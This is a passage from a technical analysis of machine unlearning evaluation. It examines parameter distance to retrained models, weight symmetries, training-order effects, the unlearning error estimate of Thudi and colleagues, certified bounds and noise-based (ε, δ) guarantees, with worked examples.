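The proof constructs two networks that differ only in the first-layer weight that multiplies the last input feature, which is 0 in one network and $\varepsilon$ in the other. Every later layer is the same in both networks and multiplies that feature by a large number $\sigma_1$ and each of the others by a smaller number $\sigma$. After all $\ell$ layers, the last feature has a weight of 0 in the first network and $\sigma_1^{\ell-1}\varepsilon$ in the second. However small $\varepsilon$ is, a large enough $\sigma_1$ makes this product arbitrarily large.

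Take three features and three layers, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma_1 = 50$. The second network's weight on the last feature is $50^2 \times 0.01 = 25$. Each network adds up its weighted features and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. The correct answer for all of these inputs is "positive":

| Input | First network's total | Second network's total |
|---|---|---|
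| Majority: (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Minority: (1, 1, −1) | 2 | −23 |
| Majority, last feature changed by 0.1: (1, 1, −0.1) | 2 | −0.5 |

The two networks are 0.01 apart in parameter distance. The second misclassifies every member of the minority, and shifting one feature by 0.1 is enough to make it misclassify the majority too. With a minority of 1%, the networks' adversarial errors differ by at least 98 percentage points.

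This is compatible with the result by Thudi and colleagues that outputs converge as the parameter distance goes to zero. Thudi and colleagues fix one retrained network and let the unlearned weights approach it. In the example, if the later layers stay fixed, the second network's weight on the last feature is $2500\varepsilon$, so the network classifies the minority correctly once $\varepsilon$ falls below 0.0008. Goel and colleagues instead choose $\varepsilon$ first and then pick a $\sigma_1$ large enough to offset it. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a $\sigma_1$ of 450 restores both failures. For any given network, some distance is therefore small enough to guarantee similar outputs on a given dataset, but no single distance is small enough for every network.

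*Learning to Unlearn* (2026) gives a bound that depends on the same kind of constant. It trains a second neural network to output the unlearned weights directly, and proves that for a multilayer perceptron

$$L(\text{unlearned}) \le L(\text{retrained}) + C\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the mean squared error in the predicted weights and $C$ is a finite number set by the perceptron's structure. In the three-feature example, raising $\sigma_1$ increases the loss on the minority without limit while the distance stays at 0.01. So $C$ cannot depend only on the number and width of the layers. It also has to reflect how large the weights are, and without a value for it the bound cannot tell anyone whether a particular error is small enough.

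Nobody trained the networks in the proof, and ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would be unlikely to produce networks so lopsided. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that networks with close weights behave similarly, but it does not show that they usually behave very differently.

### Weighting the distance by curvature

If some directions matter more than others, an obvious remedy is to count them more:

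$$d_H(w_u, w_r) = \sqrt{(w_u - w_r)^\top H\,(w_u - w_r)}$$

The quadratic term predicts a rise in loss equal to half the square of this distance. In the earlier example, the weighted distance is 3.16 for the error of 0.1 along the steep axis and 0.2 for the error of 2 along the flat axis, so the error that raises the loss more now has the larger distance. Computing the distance takes only one Hessian-vector product, averaged over the data of interest. Qiao and colleagues compute such products for their own method, though they report only the unweighted distance.

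A neural network's Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, so the quantity under the square root may be negative. The Fisher information matrix avoids this because it measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to each change in the weights, which is never negative. Both versions rely on a local approximation that may be poor for a move as long as 2.21, and neither detects changes in batch normalisation's stored averages.

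A bigger problem is that curvature depends on the data used to compute it. In the three-feature example, the last feature is zero in every majority input, so changing its weight doesn't affect the majority's loss, and the curvature along that weight is zero. A distance weighted by the majority's curvature would therefore be zero between the two networks, which is worse than the plain distance of 0.01.

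Unlearning has the same difficulty with the retain set. In the linear regression by Guo and colleagues, each weight matters to only one training example, so once that example is gone, the loss on the retain set has no curvature along its weight. A distance weighted by the retain set's curvature would therefore leave out the one weight that reveals the deleted example, while a distance weighted by the forget set's curvature would include it. Weighting by the retain set alone mostly measures whether the model still works, so it seems sensible to report the unweighted distance together with separate weighted distances for the retain set, the forget set and any small groups of concern.

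### Distance and the risk of membership inference

Thudi and colleagues trained 27 triplets of original, unlearned and retrained models, in which distance barely correlated with the risk of membership inference (−0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100). The triplets used the image networks ResNet-18 and VGG-19 and differed in training length, batch size, learning rate and other settings.

Their privacy risk score estimates the probability that the deleted example was in the training data, given the unlearned model's output on it. To calibrate the score, they trained a separate model on half the training set and compared its output distributions on training and test examples with the same label. If being close to the retrained model protected the deleted example, the correlations between distance and risk score would be positive.

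These correlations are imprecise because there are so few triplets. Even if each correlation used all 27 triplets, the 95% intervals would run from about −0.60 to 0.10 and from −0.40 to 0.36. These intervals rule out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one.

The comparison is also biased against distance in two ways. First, the triplets came from different training settings, and longer training or a higher learning rate can change the distance for reasons unrelated to the deleted example. Second, the risk score is computed on the unlearned model alone. A typical example may be mistaken for a training example even when the score is computed on the retrained model, as Thudi and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss false positives. In that case, a perfectly unlearned model would have a distance of zero and a high risk score. A fairer test would use one training setting and compare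 distance with the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' scores.

A second experiment by Thudi and colleagues supports the same conclusion as the first. They added a penalty during training that keeps the final weights closer to the initial ones, then unlearned the deleted example by adding back its gradient. Stronger penalties greatly reduced the distance to the retrained model but had no consistent effect on the risk score. Without any penalty, unlearning already cut the score by roughly half.

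The ResNet-18 experiments by Qiao and colleagues include a membership attack too. They report its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training example above a random unseen one, for which 0.5 is guessing:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned | NegGrad | Hessian-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| LFW | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| CelebA | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

On LFW, the model closest to the retrained one has the highest attack AUC. On CelebA, NegGrad looks the safest, but the model does worse than random guessing. If the attack was scored on the 50 forgotten images, each AUC has a standard error of at least 0.04, so most of these differences could be noise. The table also omits the retrained model's AUC, which an unlearned model should match.

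*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) tries to avoid choosing between weights and behaviour by measuring how quickly a model relearns the forgotten data, which depends on both. Thudi and colleagues leave the choice to the application. They can measure how much a method reduces the distance relative to a baseline, but they have no threshold below which a model counts as having unlearned.

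## When a large distance does not mean incomplete forgetting

A model that has never encountered the forget set can be very far from any particular retrained model, because training on the same data can produce many different lists of weights, and some very different lists compute exactly the same function. Andreou and colleagues can therefore be quite wrong when they interpret a larger distance to the retrained model as worse unlearning.

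### Different weights, identical outputs

A hidden unit multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The most common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. An outgoing weight then multiplies the unit's value. Here are two small networks with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

| Network | Unit 1: incoming, outgoing | Unit 2: incoming, outgoing |
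|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0), 1 | (0, 4), 2 |
| B | (0, 4), 2 | (3, 0), 1 |

Network B is network A with its hidden units swapped. For the input (1, 1), A gives $1\times3 + 2\times4 = 11$ and B gives $2\times4 + 1\times3 = 11$. They agree on every other input too, because the output is a sum and its order doesn't matter. With the incoming weights listed before the outgoing ones, A is (3, 0, 0, 4, 1, 2) and B is (0, 4, 3, 0, 2, 1), so the parameter distance is

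$$\sqrt{3^2+4^2+3^2+4^2+1^2+1^2} = \sqrt{52} \approx 7.21$$

Each list has a length of 5.48, so A is farther from B than from a network whose weights are all zero. If B were the retrained model and an unlearning method produced A, the method would match retraining on every possible input but still have a distance of 7.21.

The same thing works in any layer. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write the reordering as

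$$W_\ell' = P W_\ell \qquad b_\ell' = P b_\ell \qquad W_{\ell+1}' = W_{\ell+1}P^\top$$

where $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are a layer's incoming weights and constant terms, $W_{\ell+1}$ holds the next layer's weights, and $P$ is a matrix that shuffles the units. Shuffling the next layer's weights to match cancels the effect. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, and Ainsworth and colleagues count about $10^{3498}$ equivalent arrangements for a three-layer network of that width. For ResNet-50 they count $10^{55109}$. A parameter distance uses just one of them.

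ReLU networks can also change scale without changing their outputs. For any positive $c$, $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, so one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by $c$ and divide its outgoing weight by $c$. With $c = 10$, unit 1 of network A goes from (3, 0) and 1 to (30, 0) and 0.1. The outputs stay the same, but the weights have moved by

$$\sqrt{27^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 27.0$$

The distance grows without limit as $c$ increases. Reordering can move the weights by at most twice the length of the weight vector, because it leaves that length unchanged. In practice, weight decay discourages lopsided scales because it penalizes squared weights, and those of unit 1 add up to 10 before the rescaling and about 900 after it. Ainsworth and colleagues mention rescaling and moving features between layers as other symmetries, but say it is unclear how much they matter.

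### What decides where a training run ends

Before training, the hidden units in a layer differ only in their random starting weights. The seed therefore largely determines which unit learns which feature, and there is no reason to expect two runs with different seeds to learn a feature in the same unit. The runs may also learn slightly different features.

Batch order also matters when the starting weights are identical. The first few steps use different examples and leave a small gap between the runs. Each later step multiplies that gap by about $1 - \eta\lambda$ along each axis, so the gap grows where the curvature $\lambda$ is negative. At a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001 and a curvature of −10, the factor is 1.01. If that persisted, a rounding difference of $10^{-7}$ in one weight would grow to about 0.000014 after 500 steps and to 1 after roughly 1,620. Curvature changes during training,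 so real growth is less regular, but floating-point noise can become visible this way in a long run.

### Retrained models as far from each other as from the original

In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the distance comes from differences between runs. They studied federated learning, in which several participants, called clients, train a shared model by exchanging updates but not their data. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, then retrained it three times without one of the clients.

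| Model | Accuracy on the removed client's data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.37% | 76.08% |
| Retrained 0 | 79.06% | 73.96% |
| Retrained 1 | 80.28% | 74.52% |
| Retrained 2 | 80.49% | 75.31% |

The original model is about 19 points more accurate on the removed client's data than any retrained model, so it has clearly not forgotten that data. Parameter distance barely reflects this difference. Retrained model 0 is 141.757 from the original model and 141.913 from retrained model 1, so it is about 0.1% closer to the original than to another retrained model. If retrained model 1 were the output of an unlearning method and retrained model 0 were the reference, the output's distance would be 1.001 times the original model's, and retraining from scratch would score slightly worse than leaving the model unedited.

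The cosine similarity between the retrained models' weights was close to zero, which helps explain the numbers. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart, so a distance of 141 is what one would expect from two unrelated weight lists of length 100. If $s$ is the distance due to the seed and $e$ is a perpendicular shift due to the forget set, the total is

$$\sqrt{s^2 + e^2} \approx s + \frac{e^2}{2s}$$

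With $s = 141.9$, a shift of 2 adds only 0.014. Even a shift of 10 adds just 0.35.

The experiment used one architecture and removed one client, and the near-zero cosine suggests that the runs did not share initial weights. The result is therefore strong evidence against comparing unpaired runs, but it does not test paired ones.

Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) found in *Unmerge* that models retrained from scratch had a cosine of about 0.005 with each other. When training began from a shared pretrained model, the distance between retrained models was 0.718–0.731, while the unedited model's distance to a retrained model was 0.751. Starting from pretrained weights therefore makes the forget set's influence visible in the distance, but even a perfect unlearning method could be expected to reduce that distance by only about 3–4%.

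### A random network has nothing to forget

Goel and colleagues give the more extreme example of an untrained network with random weights. It contains no information about the forget set, yet its weights and outputs can be arbitrarily far from the retrained model's. Their version of indistinguishability allows any training procedure on the retain set, including one that ignores the data and returns random weights, so the random network counts as having unlearned perfectly.

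A model can differ from the retrained reference for reasons other than leftover information. The random network differs because it learned too little. Retraining can still fairly be defended as the reference, since nobody wants a random network and unlearning is supposed to reproduce what the original training procedure would have made of the retain set.

Useful models can be in the same position. *Machine Unlearning: Definitions, Methods, and Auditing for Trustworthy AI*, slides by Fabian Pedregosa, describes a 2023 competition that scored methods by comparing the outputs of unlearned and retrained models on forgotten examples. Among 1,121 teams, the fourth-placed entry reset or pruned 99% of the weights and then fine-tuned on the retain set. Part of the fifth-placed entry transposed the weights in every convolutional layer before retraining. The slides give no parameter distances for these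 entries, but such drastic changes are unlikely to have left the weights near those of a given retrained model.

### The same data in a different order

The order of training can separate models even when there are no hidden units to swap and no random seed. Yu and colleagues prove this for linear regression trained in stages, where each stage minimises

$$\lVert X\theta - y\rVert_2^2 + \mu\,\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\rVert_2^2$$

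Here $X$ and $y$ are the stage's inputs and labels, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ is the weights at the end of the previous stage. The second term is a ridge penalty, which keeps $\theta$ close to $\theta_{\text{prev}}$.

Suppose a model has one weight, every input is 1 and $\mu = 1$, so each stage moves the weight halfway to the label. Stage A has the label 2, stage B has the label 6, and the weight starts at 0. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 1 and then 3.5. Training on B and then A moves it to 3 and then 2.5. Gradient ascent on A's squared error is used to forget A, and with a learning rate of 0.05, each step increases the weight's distance from 2 by 10%. The model retrained on B alone has a weight of 3.

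| Ascent steps | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 4.92 | 2.97 | 1.95 |
| 20 | 12.09 | 5.36 | 6.73 |

After seven steps of the same algorithm on the same data, one model almost matches the retrained model, while the other is nearly four times as far from it as before the edit.

The general proof has the same structure. Let $X_U$ and $y_U$ be the $k$ forget examples and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step of gradient ascent is

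$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top\big(X_U\theta_{t-1} - y_U\big)$$

Subtracting this update for one model from the same update for the other cancels the labels. If $\delta_t$ is the difference between their weights,

$$\delta_t = (I + M)\,\delta_{t-1} \qquad\qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U$$

The part of the difference that lies in the directions of the forget inputs, $\delta_U$, grows at every step, and the rest stays fixed. On $m$ test inputs, the average squared difference $d_t$ between the two models' predictions eventually satisfies

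$$d_t \ge \frac{\sigma^2\,\lVert\delta_U\rVert_2^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

where $\rho$ is a positive growth rate and $\sigma$ measures how strongly the test inputs respond to those directions. If both models were within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the retrained model, they would be within $4\varepsilon$ of each other. Once $d_t$ exceeds $4\varepsilon$, at least one of them must have failed.

The theorem assumes that the model has more weights than examples. It also assumes that the data come from continuous distributions, so that the two training orders almost surely give different weights in the directions that matter. No forget input can be a combination of the others, there must be at least as many test inputs as forget inputs, and both models must receive the same number of steps at the same learning rate. The bound applies only after some number of steps, so it does not rule out success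 with a very short run. It also does not cover methods that use the retain set, prepare for unlearning during training, or carry a certified guarantee.

Yu and colleagues tested whether training order matters early on in practice by fine-tuning five Llama and Qwen language models in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, and the other three kept their order. They then unlearned the refusals using only the forget set, with gradient ascent or one of two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last. Training order also affected other abilities. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama, the change in maths accuracy after gradient ascent differed by 24 points between orders.

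In a smaller experiment on how far forgetting spreads, the researchers taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama two compliant phrasings and a refusal for each of 40 unsafe requests, in all six possible orders. They then made it unlearn one of the compliant phrasings. The model also forgot the other phrasing in the two orders where it had learned the target phrasing first, but retained it in the other four.

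Because limited resources restricted repetitions, Yu and colleagues report confidence intervals for one model, over four seeds. The intervals started narrow and widened as unlearning went on. The experiments are good evidence that order matters for these methods, but they don't establish that the exponential growth in the theorem occurs in language models.

Yu and colleagues conclude that for models trained in stages, a method that uses only forget-set gradients and ignores the training history cannot always match retraining. The retrained model also depends on the order of the stages. In the one-weight example, if A and B are both in the retain set and the forget set was a third stage, retraining gives 3.5 in one order and 2.5 in the other. Neither result is more correct unless the order is specified, so "the retrained model" should mean a model retrained with the stages in their original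 order. Comparing outputs instead of weights does not avoid this problem, because in this example the weight is also the prediction.

### What pairing fixes

Paired retraining reuses the original initial weights and batch order. This removes most of the arbitrary differences between the original and retrained models, because both runs start with their hidden units in the same positions and go through the training stages in the same order.

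Pairing still leaves rounding noise, and it requires records of the original run that many developers won't have kept. It also can't make the measure fair to every unlearning method. For example, the method by Wei and colleagues randomises the weights that matter least to the remaining clients, about 40% of them in one setting, and then fine-tunes the model. On CIFAR-100 with unevenly distributed data, the resulting model's accuracy on the removed client's most strongly memorised examples was 27.25%, compared with 21.74% for retraining and at least 42.90% for the other methods. Even if the forgetting were complete, nothing in the method would return the randomised weights to the values they would have in a paired run.

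### Aligning the units before subtracting

If the trouble is that hidden units are in a different order, one can look for the order that brings the networks closest together:

$$d_{\text{aligned}}(w_u, w_r) = \min_\pi \lVert w_u - \pi(w_r)\rVert_2$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the reorderings that preserve the network's outputs. For networks A and B, the aligned distance is zero. Ainsworth and colleagues minimise the same quantity in order to merge models. They start with some order for every layer, then find the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed. That smaller task is an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs, which computers solve exactly and quickly. They repeat it across layers until nothing improves, usually within seconds or a few minutes. Alternatively, one can match units that respond similarly to the same data.

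Finding the best ordering for all layers at once is NP-hard in networks with more than two layers. The procedure can therefore stop at a poor ordering, and the distance it gives is only an upper limit on the aligned distance.

Aligning two models can change the loss along the line between them. The network halfway between A and B has two hidden units, each with incoming weights of (1.5, 2) and an outgoing weight of 1.5. For the input (1, 0), it outputs 4.5, although A and B both output 3. Wei and colleagues found that loss rose sharply along the straight line from their original model to a retrained one, and concluded that the two lie in different basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss. They do not report reordering the units first, so some of that rise may come from the ordering. Ainsworth and colleagues found no loss barrier between two independently trained ResNets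 on CIFAR-10 after aligning them.

*Model Merging* (2026) describes the conjecture behind this work, that most trained solutions share one basin once their units are in a matching order. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) extends alignment to transformers, so that weight changes from fine-tuning one model can be transferred to another. Ainsworth and colleagues construct networks that no reordering of units can connect, though ordinary training did not produce them.

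Networks in the same basin can have different weights, so separately trained networks can remain far apart after alignment. Reordering units also doesn't remove differences in scale. For simple ReLU networks, one could remove these by rescaling each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length before subtracting. We also can't infer much about privacy from a shared basin. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, found that models in the same basin can differ substantially on privacy metrics.

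### Comparing with the seed-to-seed distance

Another option is to retrain several times and report the distances between the retrained models alongside the unlearned model's distance. This comparison shows when the measure cannot work. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the original model is as close to a retrained model as another retrained model is, so no unlearning method could show a meaningful improvement. A reader without this comparison could mistake the distance of 141.757 for a failure to forget.

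Comparing the unlearned model's distance with the distances between models retrained from different seeds does not make the measure more sensitive. If the original model already falls within the seed-to-seed range, an unlearned model falling within it is not evidence of forgetting. The comparison also requires at least two retraining runs, and ideally more, although unlearning is meant to avoid even one. If alignment is used to reduce the unlearned model's distance, it also needs to be applied when measuring the distances between retrained models.

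A distance far outside the range is more informative. *Lethe* (2026), a benchmark for federated unlearning in medical imaging, reports an average distance of about 0.35 on classification tasks before unlearning. Gentle methods ended at about 0.2–0.5, while gradient ascent reached 28 on questions about images. Without a seed-to-seed distance, it is hard to tell whether 0.2 is a real improvement on 0.35, but a distance of 28 is much more likely to mean that the edit produced a model retraining would not.

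### Whether to measure weights at all

Wei and colleagues conclude that parameter distance is not an effective way to evaluate unlearning. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, also recommend comparing outputs instead, because outputs don't depend on how the hidden units are ordered. Their own results support this. They divide the parameter distance by the norm of the retrained model's weight vector and report 0.032 for the full method in the text, but 1.409 in their table of variants. The other variants range from 1.406 to 1.413. All of these are close to $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.414), the value expected for two unrelated weight vectors of equal norm. If the table is right, the measure could not distinguish the variants, even though the full method's outputs were very close to the retrained model's, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of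 0.0023.

Parameter distance is easiest to justify for convex models. Linear and logistic regression have no hidden units to reorder, and with a strongly convex loss, training to convergence gives the same weights whatever the seed. The guarantees on distance also depend on strong convexity. Mahdavi and colleagues assume it for theirs. *f-FUM* (2026) assumes it only near the solution, and cautions that in a neural network the minimum used in its analysis need not match the weights from an actual retraining run.

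Using the distance is also reasonable for short paired runs of a neural network, because the two runs have had little time to separate for reasons unrelated to the forget set. How short the runs must be depends on the network, but one can check by running the paired retraining twice. If the two results are much closer to each other than either is to the original model, the distance can detect the forget set's influence. The measurements by Wei and colleagues are a strong reason not to use the distance for unpaired networks trained from scratch.

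## Estimating or bounding the distance without a retrained model

Measuring the distance requires a retrained model, and anyone who has one could deploy it instead of the unlearned model. Thudi and colleagues raise this objection against their own preferred metric, and Qiao and colleagues call retraining for measurement impractical in real-world applications. The usual reply is that developers measure the distance to test a method before relying on it. A developer chooses some test deletions, retrains for each one and checks how close the unlearning method gets. If the results are good, the developer uses the method on real requests without retraining.

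Retraining for a sample of test deletions is practical with a small model. Qiao and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in about eight minutes, so 59 test deletions would take under eight hours. If a method came within the required distance on all 59, one could be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than 5% of similar deletions. Seven successes, one for each seed in their MNIST experiments, would only show with the same confidence that the failure rate is at most 35%.

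These figures may not hold for real deletion requests, which may well differ from the test deletions. People who ask for deletion may have unusual data, and the Newton step and the infinitesimal jackknife work much better on some examples than on others. Real requests may also be larger. In a single-seed test on the small convolutional network, the Hessian-free method's distance rose from 0.167 when Qiao and colleagues deleted 1% of the data to 0.825 when they deleted 30%. Requests also arrive one after another, so the errors of successive edits can add up. Developers of a very large model can probably afford to retrain only a smaller version, and then they have to assume that the result also holds for the large one.

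### An estimate from the training run

Thudi and colleagues proposed a substitute for the distance, called unlearning error, that needs no retrained model. They derive it by expanding gradient descent around the initial weights $w_0$. Let $g_i$ and $H_i$ be the gradient and Hessian on batch $i$, both taken at $w_0$. The first step gives $w_1 = w_0 - \eta g_0$. The second step uses the gradient at $w_1$, which is approximately $g_1 + H_1(w_1 - w_0) = g_1 - \eta H_1 g_0$, so

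$$w_2 \approx w_0 - \eta\,(g_0 + g_1) + \eta^2 H_1 g_0$$

After $t$ steps, leaving out higher powers of $\eta$,

$$w_t \approx w_0 - \eta\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} g_i + \eta^2\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} H_i \sum_{j<i} g_j$$

A deleted example's share of the first sum is easy to remove. The single-gradient method of Thudi and colleagues does this by adding back the example's gradient at the initial weights. The second sum is much harder to undo because it multiplies each gradient by the Hessians of later batches. Removing one batch's terms would take at least $t-1$ Hessian-vector products, so they leave the second sum in place and use an estimate of its length as a proxy for the distance.

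To get the estimate, they replace the gradients up to step $i$ with a proportional share of the total movement, $\frac{i}{t}(w_t - w_0)$. They also replace each Hessian with its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. Adding up $i$ from 1 to $t-1$ gives $(t^2-t)/2$, so the unlearning error is

$$e = \eta^2\cdot\frac{\lVert w_t - w_0\rVert_2}{t}\cdot\sigma_{\text{avg}}\cdot\frac{t^2 - t}{2}$$

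Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is the number of steps, $\lVert w_t - w_0\rVert_2$ is how far the weights moved during training, and $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of the largest singular values. With a learning rate of 0.01, 1,001 steps, a movement of 5 and an average singular value of 10, $e$ is 2.5. Using the highest singular value from any step would give an upper limit on the estimated term. Thudi and colleagues use the average because it is closer to the typical size, but the result is not a bound.

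The derivation seems to contain a slip. The weights move by about $-\eta$ times the sum of the gradients, so replacing that sum with the movement should cancel one factor of $\eta$, leaving $\eta$ where the formula has $\eta^2$. This does not affect a correlation across runs with the same learning rate, and Thudi and colleagues do not list the learning rate among the settings they varied when testing the formula. It would affect comparisons between runs with different rates.

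The expansion also breaks down in long runs. For a single weight with a curvature of 10 and a learning rate of 0.001, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.99, so about 0.00004 of the distance remains after 1,000 steps. The first-order expansion gives −9 for that fraction, and adding the second-order term gives about 41. Experiments therefore have to justify using the formula for realistic training runs.

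A more basic limitation is that the formula includes neither the forget set nor the unlearned weights. The unlearning error is therefore the same for any two unlearning methods applied to the same original model, and for leaving the model alone. Thudi and colleagues present it as an advantage that developers can calculate $e$ before unlearning anything. Doing so can help them choose a training setup that will be easy to undo, but $e$ can't show whether a particular edit worked.

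### What the correlations show

Thudi and colleagues compared unlearning error with the true distance after single-gradient unlearning and found these Pearson correlations:

| What they varied | Model and data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps, from the start | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.934 |
| Training steps, after 80 earlier passes | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.967 |
| Strength of a training penalty | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 |
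| Strength of a training penalty | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| Strength of a training penalty | DistilBERT, film reviews | 0.998 |

Much of the correlation over training steps could arise because unlearning error and the distance both grow with the length of training. Unlearning error contains the number of steps as a factor, and two runs that differ at one step usually drift further apart as training continues. Any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate strongly. For example, the numbers from 1 to 100 have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares. Thudi and colleagues do not report how well the step count alone predicts the distance, which would be the obvious control.

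The reference model in these tests is also unusual because it skips only one batch, the first after any earlier training, and then continues on the same batches as the original. In the run with 80 earlier passes, the "retrained" model had therefore already trained on the deleted batch many times. The distance measures how skipping one step affects the rest of the run, which is much narrower than the effect of never training on the data.

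Training length can't explain the correlations over penalty strength, because the number of steps was fixed. The penalty, which discourages a wide spread among the model's output scores, makes the weights move less during training and hardly changes the singular values. With the other factors in the formula nearly constant, unlearning error is roughly proportional to the movement $\lVert w_t - w_0\rVert_2$. These results are decent evidence that models whose weights move less during training are easier to return to the retrained weights, but they barely test the rest of the formula.

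The highest coefficient, 0.998, comes from only a few models. Seven penalty settings for DistilBERT, a small language model, are enough to reproduce it. In those seven, unlearning error is 5 to 21 times the true distance, so its raw value can't be used as an estimate. The order is also wrong among the closest models. From the second-strongest penalty to the strongest, unlearning error falls from 5.60 to 2.57 while the distance rises from 0.43 to 0.48.

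A broader comparison covered 160 training setups that varied in architecture, batch size, penalty and amount of earlier training. The correlations were 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100. With a different unlearning method, which adds back the recorded updates from the deleted data, they were 0.91 and 0.81 over 104 setups. These results are fairly good support for using unlearning error to rank training setups.

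Ranking models by unlearning error alone would favor those that have learned very little. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty cut unlearning error from 132 to 11.5, but accuracy fell from 77% to 35%. For DistilBERT, by contrast, a moderate penalty reduced unlearning error from 85.1 to 8.9 and the true distance from 4.35 to 0.57, with accuracy almost unchanged at 92%.

### Proving a bound

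Certified unlearning methods replace the estimate with a mathematical upper limit. For their Hessian-free method, Qiao and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

$$\lVert w_u - w_r\rVert_2 \lesssim \eta\, G\, m\, \rho^{T}$$

where $\eta$ is the initial learning rate, $G$ is the largest gradient length during training, $m$ is the number of deleted examples and $T$ is the total number of steps. The number $\rho$ limits how much of an earlier error survives each later step. If every curvature lies between $\lambda$ and $M$,

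$$\rho = \max\big\{|1-\eta\lambda|,\ |1-\eta M|\big\}$$

The bound can shrink only if $\rho$ is below 1, which requires a strongly convex loss ($\lambda > 0$) and a learning rate below $2/M$. With $\eta = 0.05$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and a moderate $M$, $\rho$ is 0.975. Qiao and colleagues' logistic regression runs on MNIST last 480 steps, over which $\rho^T$ falls to about 0.000005. A larger dataset means more steps per pass, so they conclude that the error falls exponentially with the number of training examples $n$. The corresponding limit for the older methods is of order $m^2/n^2$.

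The exponential rate looks too good. The proof also requires the learning rate to shrink at every step by a factor $q$ smaller than $\rho$, and a smaller learning rate removes less of the earlier error. After $k$ steps, the surviving fraction per step is $1 - \eta\lambda q^k$, which approaches 1. Over the whole run, the fraction of an early error that survives is

$$\prod_{k}\big(1-\eta\lambda q^k\big) \approx \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\eta\lambda}{1-q}\Big)$$

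If $\rho = 1-\eta\lambda$ and $q < \rho$, the exponent lies between −1 and 0, so at least about a third of the early error survives however long training continues. Qiao and colleagues accept that $\rho$ approaches 1 as the number of steps grows without limit, but reply that real training stops in finite time. In their test of up to 100 passes through the data, the distance levelled off for both logistic regression and the convolutional network.

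For deep networks, the bound can be vacuous, meaning so large that it rules nothing out. The proof does not need convexity, but without it $\rho$ is not guaranteed to be below 1. A flat direction gives a factor of 1, and negative curvature gives a factor above 1. Even a factor of 1.01, raised to the power of the 7,840 steps in the CIFAR-10 run, is about $10^{34}$. Actual errors may be far smaller, because the curvature and the worst direction change during training, but the bound assumes the worst case at every step.

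Adding a large penalty on squared weights would raise every curvature and could bring $\rho$ below 1, but it would also change the model. Qiao and colleagues suggest using either this penalty or a small learning rate, and say they know of no popular non-convex problem that meets all the conditions of their theorem.

### From a bound to an (ε, δ) guarantee

A proven bound on the distance becomes an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee once the developer adds enough random noise to hide the remaining difference. If $\Delta$ is the bound, the standard recipe is to add independent Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation

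$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The guarantee compares the noisy unlearned model with a retrained model that has the same kind of noise. Their weights then follow two identical bell curves whose centres are at most $\Delta$ apart. Measure position $x$ along the line from the unlearned centre to the retrained one. If the centres are exactly $\Delta$ apart, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

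$$\ln\frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)} = \frac{\Delta^2 - 2\Delta x}{2\sigma^2}$$

This exceeds $\varepsilon$ only when the noise pushes the unlearned model away from the retrained centre by more than $\varepsilon\sigma/\Delta - \Delta/2\sigma$ standard deviations. Increasing $\sigma$ makes that less likely, and the formula sets $\sigma$ large enough to keep the probability below $\delta$. This version holds only for $\varepsilon$ up to 1.

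Suppose $\Delta$ is 0.21, the distance that Qiao and colleagues measured for logistic regression at 30% deletion. Take $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, which they used for the same kind of model at 20% deletion:

$$\sigma = 0.21\times\sqrt{2\ln 1250} \approx 0.79$$

That is the noise in each weight, so over 7,850 weights the noise vector has a length of about $0.79\times\sqrt{7850} \approx 70$, more than 300 times the distance it hides. Nearly all of the noise lies in directions where the two models do not differ, but the developer has to add it in every direction because nobody knows which way they differ without retraining.

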